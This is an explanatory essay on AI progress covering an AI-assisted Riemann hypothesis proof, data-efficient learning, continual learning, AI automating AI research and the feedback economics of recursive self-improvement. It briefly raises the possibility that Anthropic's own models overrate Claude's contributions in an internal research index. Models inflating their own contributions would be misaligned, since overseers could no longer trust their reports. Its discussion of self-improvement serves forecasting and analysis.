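The theorem is about as certain as a theorem can be, but mathematicians are still working out why it is true. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and also published a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the short version and wrote a 265-page account of the ideas. Several intermediate results still lack a proof that people can readily follow, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

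Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas that Rubinstein identified. The proof constructs objects that must be divisible by a very high power of a number but can't be very large. In a simple case, these two constraints determine a number exactly, because zero is the only non-negative whole number that is smaller than $2^{100}$ and divisible by it. The full proof applies the same kind of reasoning to much more complicated objects.

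Two longer reconstructions are 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI wrote much of both and nobody independent has reviewed either in full. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page explanation of the main mechanism. The company Axiom Math has announced an extension to further functions. The extension relies on three outside theorems that reviewers still have to check against the published versions.

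As of early December, no journal had published a complete, human-readable account, and the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

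De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight, and that these AI proofs haven't. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. These are serious complaints about how mathematicians should work, but they are less relevant to what AI can do, because the deductions are valid whether or not they give people insight.

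### Two readings of the proof

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at Meta, thinks the proof shows that intelligence is no longer the obstacle. He wrote that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He argues that the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever posed, and that AI research is certainly less demanding. He concludes that models will be intelligent enough to automate AI research and speed up biology, economics and much else, as Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving*.

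The proof counts heavily against the idea that language models can only recombine close copies of what they have read. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, had said in March that people prize the problem partly because a solution would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Early reviewers say that the proof applies methods from another branch of number theory to the whole numbers, which sounds like such a connection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, calls it the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, so the problem was not chosen afterwards to make AI look good. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

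But Wang's argument relies on the assumption that problems lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that anyone who can solve the hardest can solve the rest. We judge people roughly this way, but the assumption often fails for machines. For a person, designing an AI evaluation is much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, yet in the same month as the proof, METR reported that its staff considered none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. METR may not have tested the version of Claude that Alpöge used.

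Software can also check proofs, which it can't do for most work, so a model searching for a proof can discard every step that Lean rejects. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky finds that prospect alarming, but his claim is narrower than Wang's. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

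The checker can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lean can reject a false step but can't identify which valid steps lead toward a solution. Someone had to judge which ideas were promising, and by Alpöge's account Claude did a good deal of that. So the model has some judgement that a checker can't supply, at least in mathematics.

Some mathematical work, such as explaining a proof, has no checker. In August Alpöge announced the solution to another old problem, this one in geometry, in a paper of nearly 100 pages that he wrote using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, an expert in the field, described the paper as "so poorly written", according to *Quanta Magazine*. The poor writing can't have come from a lack of knowledge of the subject, since the model had just helped to solve the problem. The example supports the view that the checker matters, but Alpöge was in a hurry, and developers may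 have put little effort into teaching models to explain mathematics.

A better test would give models everything Wang says they lack and set them work that no program can grade. Suppose researchers find 100 pairs of similar towns that want to redesign their bus routes. In each pair, a coin toss decides which town adopts a model's plan and which adopts an experienced planner's. The model and the planner receive the same documents, tools and working time, and a year later the researchers count the passengers. If the two are equally good, the number of pairs in which the model's town has more passengers will almost always be between 40 and 60. Wang should expect a number in that range or higher, while someone who thinks models depend on checkable answers should expect one well below 40. Both sides would have to commit to their figures beforehand, so that the likelihood ratio isn't calculated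 from figures chosen to fit the result.

Researchers could run an easier version of this test within mathematics, without waiting a year. They could ask models and mathematicians to explain the same verified proofs, give each explanation to a different group of graduate students, then ask the students to prove a variation on the theorem. If students who read the models' explanations did as well as those who read the mathematicians', the lack of an automatic checker would seem a much smaller obstacle than Wang's critics suppose.

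## Can current systems learn from little data and from experience?

Replying to Elon Musk on 22 November 2026, Yann LeCun wrote that most teenagers learn to drive in 20 hours, while Musk's "billions of hours of training data" still haven't produced a car that can drive itself in all conditions. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training (post reproduced in NDTV, 2026).

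LeCun made separate claims about what machines can do and how much data they need to learn it. A machine could drive perfectly after billions of hours of data and still be a very slow learner. This slowness would matter a great deal under François Chollet's definition of AGI but hardly at all under OpenAI's, which is based on work.

### Learning to drive

One user replied to LeCun that "technically the 17 year old had 17 years of training". A 17-year-old has spent about 90,000 waking hours watching things move, judging distances and guessing what other people will do. She also inherited a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The 20 hours of driving practice are only the last step, and machines can learn in a similar order. V-JEPA 2, for example, was trained first on internet video and then on a much smaller set of robot recordings.

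The reply explains why 20 hours can be enough, but a billion hours is still more than 10,000 times the teenager's whole waking life. However, most recorded driving is uneventful, and a teenager with 20 hours of practice isn't a good driver. New drivers crash far more often than experienced ones.

LeCun's claim about ability is easier to check. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier, and had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, counting any contact, however minor.

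LeCun was asking for "level 5", which means driving without human help in all conditions, and Waymo's cars don't do that. The company had to keep them off freeways for more than two months in 2026. Its remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles, which is more often than a licensed teenager asks for help. Waymo also expands one area at a time, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

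So LeCun is right about level 5, but his post gives a misleading impression of how well machines drive. The ride counts don't settle his point about learning. To settle it, we would need to know how much local driving Waymo needs before it can open in a new city, and whether that amount is falling.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The evidence on household robots is more favourable to LeCun. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that weren't in its training data. The robot put dishes in sinks, made beds and tidied bedrooms. Trained on data from about 100 different places, it did nearly as well as a model that had trained in the test home. But it made mistakes few eight-year-olds would make, such as repeatedly opening and closing the same drawer while putting things away.

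The chores π0.5 did in the new homes were already familiar to it. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of an earlier model from the same company on tasks they chose, with no extra training. On average, the robot got less than halfway through a task. In the RoboJEPA tests, π0.5 succeeded in only about half of its pick-and-place attempts.

Longer chores are harder still, even with practice. The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge set 50 chores in a simulated home and gave entrants 10,000 human demonstrations of them. The winner scored 26%, including partial credit. Several of these results are more than a year old, and robots have probably improved since, but they would have to improve a great deal to match a child who can tidy a stranger's kitchen after one sentence of instructions.

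### Words heard and tokens read

Language allows a better comparison of learning because researchers can count the words. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) reports that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. By 13, they have heard about 100 million. DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.1 trillion words. At 100 million words every 13 years, a child would need about 140,000 years to hear that many.

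Developers used so much text because they had it and more text gave a better model. This doesn't show that a neural network needs that much. The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from 100 million words or fewer. Another division has a limit of 10 million.

The usual grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and measures how often a model gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score about 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the results so far. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

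A small standard language model in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) also scored about 81%, after training on roughly 230 billion words. GPT-BERT matched that score with about 1/23,000 as much text. Part of the gap between children and LLMs, at least in grammar, therefore comes from how developers choose to train LLMs. But the rules when GPT-BERT competed let models train on the same text any number of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

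Models trained on about as many words as a child encounters do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists care about most. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a child moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first one would say "is the boy who smiling is happy?" Bazin and colleagues find that models trained on under 100 million words hardly beat chance on such questions, and that more text within that limit doesn't help. Children have adult-like grammar by age five, after about 50 million words.

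General understanding also lags behind grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on the BLiMP grammar test but fell well short of both that model and people on the broader GLUE tests.

Frank's study suggests one reason for the difference. He modelled the odds that a child of age $t$ says a given word as

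$$\frac{P}{1-P} \propto t^{\kappa}$$

If $\kappa = 1$, each month of listening counts as much as the last, and the odds double between the first birthday and the second. In data on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, $\kappa$ was between 10.6 and 13.3, so the odds grew at least 1,500-fold over that year. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo. Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and estimated $\kappa$ using the amount of text instead of age, and it stayed around 1.

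Children get better at learning words, but these models didn't. Some of the children's acceleration must come from growing brains and better control of the mouth, and Frank relied on parents' reports of what their children said. GPT-2 is also a poor guide to current LLMs, which can use a new word after seeing it once in a prompt. However, Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that networks develop the mechanism for learning from a prompt only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times as many words as a child hears by the age of 13. So language models can learn to learn, but they seem to need far more text than a child does before they start.

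### What a word count leaves out

Children also see, touch and act, so measured in bytes, they don't learn from little data. LeCun, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, puts all the public text on the internet at about $10^{14}$ bytes, roughly the visual information a child takes in over four years. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens comes to about ten times as many bytes, which would still equal only 40 years of sight.

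But a byte of visual data is usually worth much less than a byte of text. Someone who stares at a wall for an hour receives billions of bytes and learns almost nothing. People who are blind from birth learn to speak, reason and do skilled work, so LeCun's figure can't be the minimum amount of data needed for human intelligence.

The experiments haven't yet shown how much the other senses matter. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. As the data grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar but less well on meaning and knowledge of the world, where we would expect a child to rely on what she sees. Yet *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry using images in the BabyLM challenge beat the organisers' own baselines, and that no entry with a teacher model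 beat the best text-only ones. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the competition's image data held the image entries back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for direct experience, such as dropping a cup and watching it break.

The comparison also leaves out what children inherit. The genome is too small to store the kind of knowledge a model gains in pretraining, though some people treat evolution as the human equivalent. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or less than 800 megabytes, while Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes. Children must therefore inherit mainly a good way of learning and some useful initial wiring. This supports Ilya Sutskever's view that there is a better learning method to find. That method could still be hard to find, since evolution may have needed an enormous search to produce the genome.

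### Learning after training

An employee who is slow in her first week is usually much better after a year. An LLM whose weights change only when its developers update them has to improve in some other way between updates.

A user can give a model examples or instructions in the prompt. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But Aycock and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam found in 2025 that nearly all of the benefit came from the book's translated sentences, and hardly any from its explanations of the grammar. A good student would learn from both. The researchers tested fairly small models, so larger ones may make better use of the explanations.

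A prompt disappears when the conversation ends, so developers also let models keep *written memory*. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun and colleagues had models keep a file of useful lessons as they worked through a series of problems. In one task, the Game of 24, the player must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% after it wrote a short program to try the combinations and saved the program for later problems.

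Such files can also make a model perform worse. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a model that kept rewriting its notes while it learned to operate a set of apps. Its accuracy was 66.7% when the notes were more than 18,000 tokens long. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. Adding small separate entries instead of rewriting the whole file prevented this collapse. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) cites one study of useful memories that become faulty as models keep updating them, and another of saved skills that make agents fail.

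Developers can instead train the model further, which is called *fine-tuning*. The usual danger is catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites old knowledge. Lin and colleagues at Meta measured it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) by teaching a small model new facts and testing it on older general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its score on the older questions by 89%. They then gave the model a large table of memory slots and changed only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the older questions fell by only 11%.

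This is a large improvement, but recalling facts is much easier to test than learning a job. An 11% loss would also become serious if it happened with every new batch. A model that lost 11% of its remaining score each time would have less than a third of its original score after ten batches ($0.89^{10} \approx 0.31$).

The most ambitious approach is for a model to update its own weights during use. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write its own study material about it, and train on that material. Reinforcement learning rewarded study material that led to better answers. When the model answered questions about the passage without seeing it again, its accuracy rose from 32.7% before training to 47.0% after. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only to 33.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from the self-written material.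 But as the model studied more passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

These experiments measured different things, so we can't rank the methods by their scores. They do show why most deployed agents rely on prompts and notes. A person can read a bad note and delete it, whereas changes to the weights are hard to inspect. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists drawbacks of continual fine-tuning that include its cost, the risk of forgetting, and the lack of a reliable way to undo errors.

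### Can notes replace continual learning?

Optimists can argue that long prompts and good memory will be enough. People use notes too, and no employee remembers everything that happened at work. *Learning on the Job* (2026) claims that the feedback agents receive in their ordinary work is enough for them to learn from, even with frozen weights. Thousands of copies of a model can also share what one of them has learned, which people can't do. Developers release a new model every few months, so lessons that don't fit in notes can go into the next round of training.

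Critics reply that saving notes doesn't give a system a skill, just as a person can read every book about driving and still be unable to drive. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports that deployed agents repeat the same errors and fail to improve across a series of tasks. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that people still choose the prompt, the fine-tuning settings and what the system should look up, so "the human has been moved, not removed". Kriuk doesn't test this argument with an experiment, and models increasingly make some of these choices themselves. Still, an employee can learn from each working day without an engineer deciding what she should learn.

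The amount of experience is also a problem. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour for 1,760 hours a year would accumulate 88 million tokens, and a million-token prompt could hold only about 1% of them. The agent therefore has to choose what to keep before it knows which lessons it will need. People have to do this too, but practice changes how they see a problem, even when they couldn't write down what they learned.

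The Game of 24 suggests that notes work best when a lesson is easy to write down, since everything the model needed to remember fitted into one short program. Many lessons at work are just as easy to write down, such as which form a client prefers, and notes may be all an agent needs for them. But an experienced manager may not be able to explain how she knows that a client is about to leave. None of these experiments shows an agent building up that kind of judgement over months, so the critics describe current systems more accurately. The optimists could still be right about AGI under a definition based on economic work, if most valuable work turns out to depend on lessons that someone can write down.

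Some researchers are now trying to measure learning from experience directly. *AhaBench* (2026) tests whether agents turn experience into reusable insights, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers learning from experience over long periods, and *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) examines whether agents lose old abilities as they adapt.

The measurement that would decide the matter is a learning curve for agents and human newcomers in the same job. A company could take on 30 new employees and 30 copies of an agent for six months, with the same documents, tools and feedback. Managers, without knowing who did the work, would record the share of tasks that needed correction. If experience reduces errors at a steady rate, that share after $n$ tasks is

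$$e(n) = e_1 n^{-b}$$

where $e_1$ is the share at the start and $b$ measures how quickly the worker learns. With $b = 0.32$, errors fall by about 20% each time experience doubles. An employee who needed correction on 40% of tasks around her tenth would need it on about 8% around her 1,280th.

The tasks would have to be new each month, so that nobody could succeed by looking up an old answer. A fresh copy of the agent, without any notes, would attempt the same tasks, and the difference between the two copies would show how much the experience helped. At the end, the company would repeat some types of task from the first month to check for forgetting. If the experienced agents kept improving as quickly as the employees for all six months and retained their early skills, notes would be a substitute for continual learning in that job. If they improved for two weeks and then stopped while the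 employees kept getting better, they would lack the ability LeCun and Sutskever describe.

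## Could AI systems find the missing ideas themselves?

Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun may be right that current methods lack something essential, but AGI could still arrive soon if AI systems find the missing part. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on this, and OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the plan works, people won't need to know the path to AGI in advance, only how to build a good enough researcher.

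### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. A system can do AI research well without having every ability a person has.
2. Current methods will produce systems that do it well.
3. Developers can run many thousands of copies of such a system, and together the copies will find whatever current methods lack.
4. So developers can reach AGI even if nobody knows the path today.

The first step is plausible, since a good AI researcher doesn't have to drive a car or tidy a kitchen. The second and third are doubtful. Sarma and colleagues report the view that current systems may be unable to reach AGI or to "invent the architectures that would". On this view, the field needs conceptual leaps that models can't reliably make, so people will have to make them. The argument that AI could find the missing ideas may even be circular. If good research depends on judgement built up from experience,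 and models can't build up that judgement, then they lack what they need to find the missing idea.

An optimist can reply that models may make up for worse ideas by producing more of them. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in 100,000 of a model's. If each idea costs $10,000 to test, a success costs about $10 million with the researcher's ideas and $1 billion with the model's, which the largest companies could afford. But if each test costs $1 million, because it takes a large training run to tell whether an idea works, a success with the model's ideas costs $100 billion. The optimist's argument therefore depends largely on whether cheap experiments can identify the ideas that will work at scale.

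The argument requires only that AI find the missing idea, while people do everything else. That is less than *recursive self-improvement*, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic says AI has not reached that point. The evidence that AI can contribute to research is strong for writing code, fairly good for improving a known method, and weak for devising a new approach.

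### Writing code

Anthropic says that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its own software. The people who review this code can't keep up, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that their reviews have become the bottleneck. The company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

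$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and becomes ten times as fast, she finishes her projects only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, she would finish them only about 1.7 times as fast.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own measurements, agents in its research organisation put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight-hour human workday. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in June the agents' total was still below the human total. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though researchers also had more computing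 power by then.

These figures measure effort, and a workday of effort can produce nothing useful. The agents also needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, as the Ukrainian site Irtafax reports in *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. Help Net Security adds that agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, and says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

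Anthropic has tried to measure AI's role in its research as a whole, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as work that Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

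Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The rise is steep enough that it probably reflects a real change. But Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate them, so the figure would be too high if those models overrated Claude's contributions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also warn that companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its present pace.

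Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes its tests of the model, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This is surprising if we take the index at face value. Suppose its percentages measure working time, the 26% Claude leads now takes people no time at all, and 10% of the work hasn't changed. The remaining 64% would then have to go only 1.6 times as fast for people to finish everything in half the time. So either AI speeds up most of this work by less than that, or progress depends heavily on something other than people's time, such as computing power. AI could still be having a large effect, such as making progress 50% faster.

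Asking the people involved is an unreliable way to measure such a speed-up. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial of AI tools from early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises this problem about the staff surveys in an earlier Anthropic report. It also objects that the report did not consider that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

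### Improving a known method

Researchers can often measure an improvement with a single number, such as how long a network takes to train. An agent can then try changes and keep the ones that improve the number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many systems that work this way. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose programs and keeps the best ones to modify further. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps versions according to their scores on programming benchmarks. Other agents have beaten human results at training a small language model quickly.

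These are real contributions to AI research, and some of them affect commercial models. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. (Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention it.)

But in all of these cases, people chose the number to improve. That works well when everyone agrees on what counts as better, but less well for the abilities critics say are missing. For example, there is no agreed score for building up judgement over months of work, so an agent can't simply try changes until the score rises. A known method may also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no agent can make it more than twice as fast.

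### Originating a new approach

A system looking for something that current methods lack would have to decide what to try without a score to guide it. Kirgis and colleagues tested part of this ability. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the answers couldn't be in any training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and access to the web. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

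The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers complained of poorly chosen data and of conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. Other AI systems had pointed out many of the same faults when the agents asked them to review drafts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

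The agents did propose directions much like those the authors had followed, but they rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One of the papers scored 3 out of 4 for originality. This counts somewhat against the view that models mainly lack the capacity for conceptual leaps, since in these two cases the agents had promising ideas but didn't know how to test them properly or when to persist. Poor testing is as damaging to a search for the missing idea as a lack of ideas, because a system that discards good ideas can run for years without finding anything. But developers may find it easier to teach a model to test ideas well than to come up with good ones.

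Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had only six days, while the authors had spent months, but the agents didn't use all their time. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since. The test was also easier than finding a new path to AGI, because people had already chosen a question worth answering.

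Other evidence is more favourable to the models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which experts rated AI research ideas highly compared with ideas from people. It also cites Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Making good decisions within a project is a large part of research, but the comparison doesn't show that Claude can choose a good project to work on.

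In 2025, a peer-reviewed workshop also accepted a fully AI-generated paper for the first time, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which adds that the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short". Acceptance is weak evidence because reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 30 has a 96% chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana, the company behind the workshop paper, submitted three, which would give it a 27% chance.

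Models' recent work in mathematics is better evidence that they can contribute original ideas. But software can check each step of a proof, while testing a new way of learning requires training runs.

### When improvement feeds on itself

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

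In their model, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. If $A$ doubles, developers need only half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. $C$ is the ability of the models, and $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which $A$ increases. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage by which $Y$ rises when $X$ rises by 1%. With a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power, progress keeps accelerating if

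$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the direct effect of past improvements on the search for new ones. It is small if researchers have already found most of the easy ideas. The second term is the help from AI, because better algorithms produce a more capable model, which finds more improvements. The total has to exceed 1 because efficiency grows at the rate $\dot{A}/A$, which falls if $A$ doubles but $\dot{A}$ less than doubles.

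Suppose the first term is 0.2 and the help from AI adds 0.3, for a total of 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$ times as long as the one before. If the help from AI adds 1.3 instead, the total is 1.5, and each doubling takes only 0.71 times as long:

| Doubling of efficiency | Total of 0.5 (the loop fades) | Total of 1.5 (the loop sustains itself) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
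| Second | 17 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 3 months |

In the right-hand column, the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That can't happen in practice, because the elasticities would fall once the work ran into some limit. Even in the fading loop, help from AI cuts the time for five doublings from about 20 years to about 11.

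Cunningham and colleagues also estimate where the industry stands now. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so tripling effort triples efficiency. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to this index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

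The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI hardly sped up engineers. Staff at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

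This conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, and the estimates they list range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% per point to about 7.5%, which is below their 9%. Research effort may have grown faster than they assume, though, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

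Several things could weaken the loop. New ideas need experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If agents propose ten times as many ideas but the company has the same number of chips, most of the ideas will have to wait. Some improvements help only very large models, so they may be of little use until developers have enough chips to use them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that one AI-assisted improvement isn't enough to establish recursive self-improvement, because the gains have to continue as each system helps to build the next. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), AI companies have demonstrated research assistance but not a reliable and highly autonomous process of improvement.

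The feedback condition also doesn't determine whether AI will find what current methods lack. The loop could accelerate while models improve only at "narrow" abilities such as optimising code, which Cunningham and colleagues consider more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. Or the loop could fade after producing a method that lets models learn from experience. A forecaster should therefore estimate the speed of AI research separately from the chance that it produces the particular idea she thinks is missing.

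### How we would recognise an original idea

The transformer is a good standard for judging whether an idea has changed the field's methods. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, and within a few years nearly every leading language model used it. An AI system would match this if it proposed a way of building or training models that people hadn't suggested to it, independent groups found that the method worked at several scales, and developers then replaced their existing methods with it. The system's developers would also have to publish complete records, including the failed attempts. Otherwise outsiders couldn't tell whether the system had chosen the direction or a person had picked one good suggestion out of thousands.

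No published result is a clear candidate for a missing idea found by an AI system. Kirgis and colleagues list systems up to the middle of 2026. These mostly improve a score that people chose, and the few that write whole papers haven't changed how anyone builds models. AlphaEvolve probably comes closest, since it has found better algorithms for some mathematical and computing tasks, but people set those tasks and wrote the tests. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both described research that people still direct. A company could be keeping such an idea secret, and an idea from the autumn would hardly have had time to spread by December.

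Researchers could test for this ability now by training a model only on text from before 2017, giving it the hardware of the time, and asking it to improve machine translation. If it came up with something like the transformer and recognised that the idea was worth pursuing, that would be strong evidence that current methods can produce the kind of idea the argument depends on. Failure would be weaker evidence against this, because the model would have seen far less text than today's models, and most human researchers in 2016 didn't think of the transformer either.

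## What expert surveys say and how far to trust them

In the most quoted survey result on whether current methods will be enough, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in March 2025. Fortune (2025) took this result as support for LeCun's view that we won't get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs".

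The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, goes beyond what AAAI asked. The survey question covered all current AI approaches, and asked only whether scaling them up would achieve AGI. A researcher who expects language models to reach AGI with better memory could still answer "unlikely".

The figure also doesn't measure when respondents expect human-level AI. Sutskever would presumably have been among the 76%, yet he expects a machine that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. The respondents answered no later than early 2025, when the first reasoning models were a few months old. Anyone who took "scaling up" to mean larger pretraining runs was judging something much narrower than current methods as a whole.

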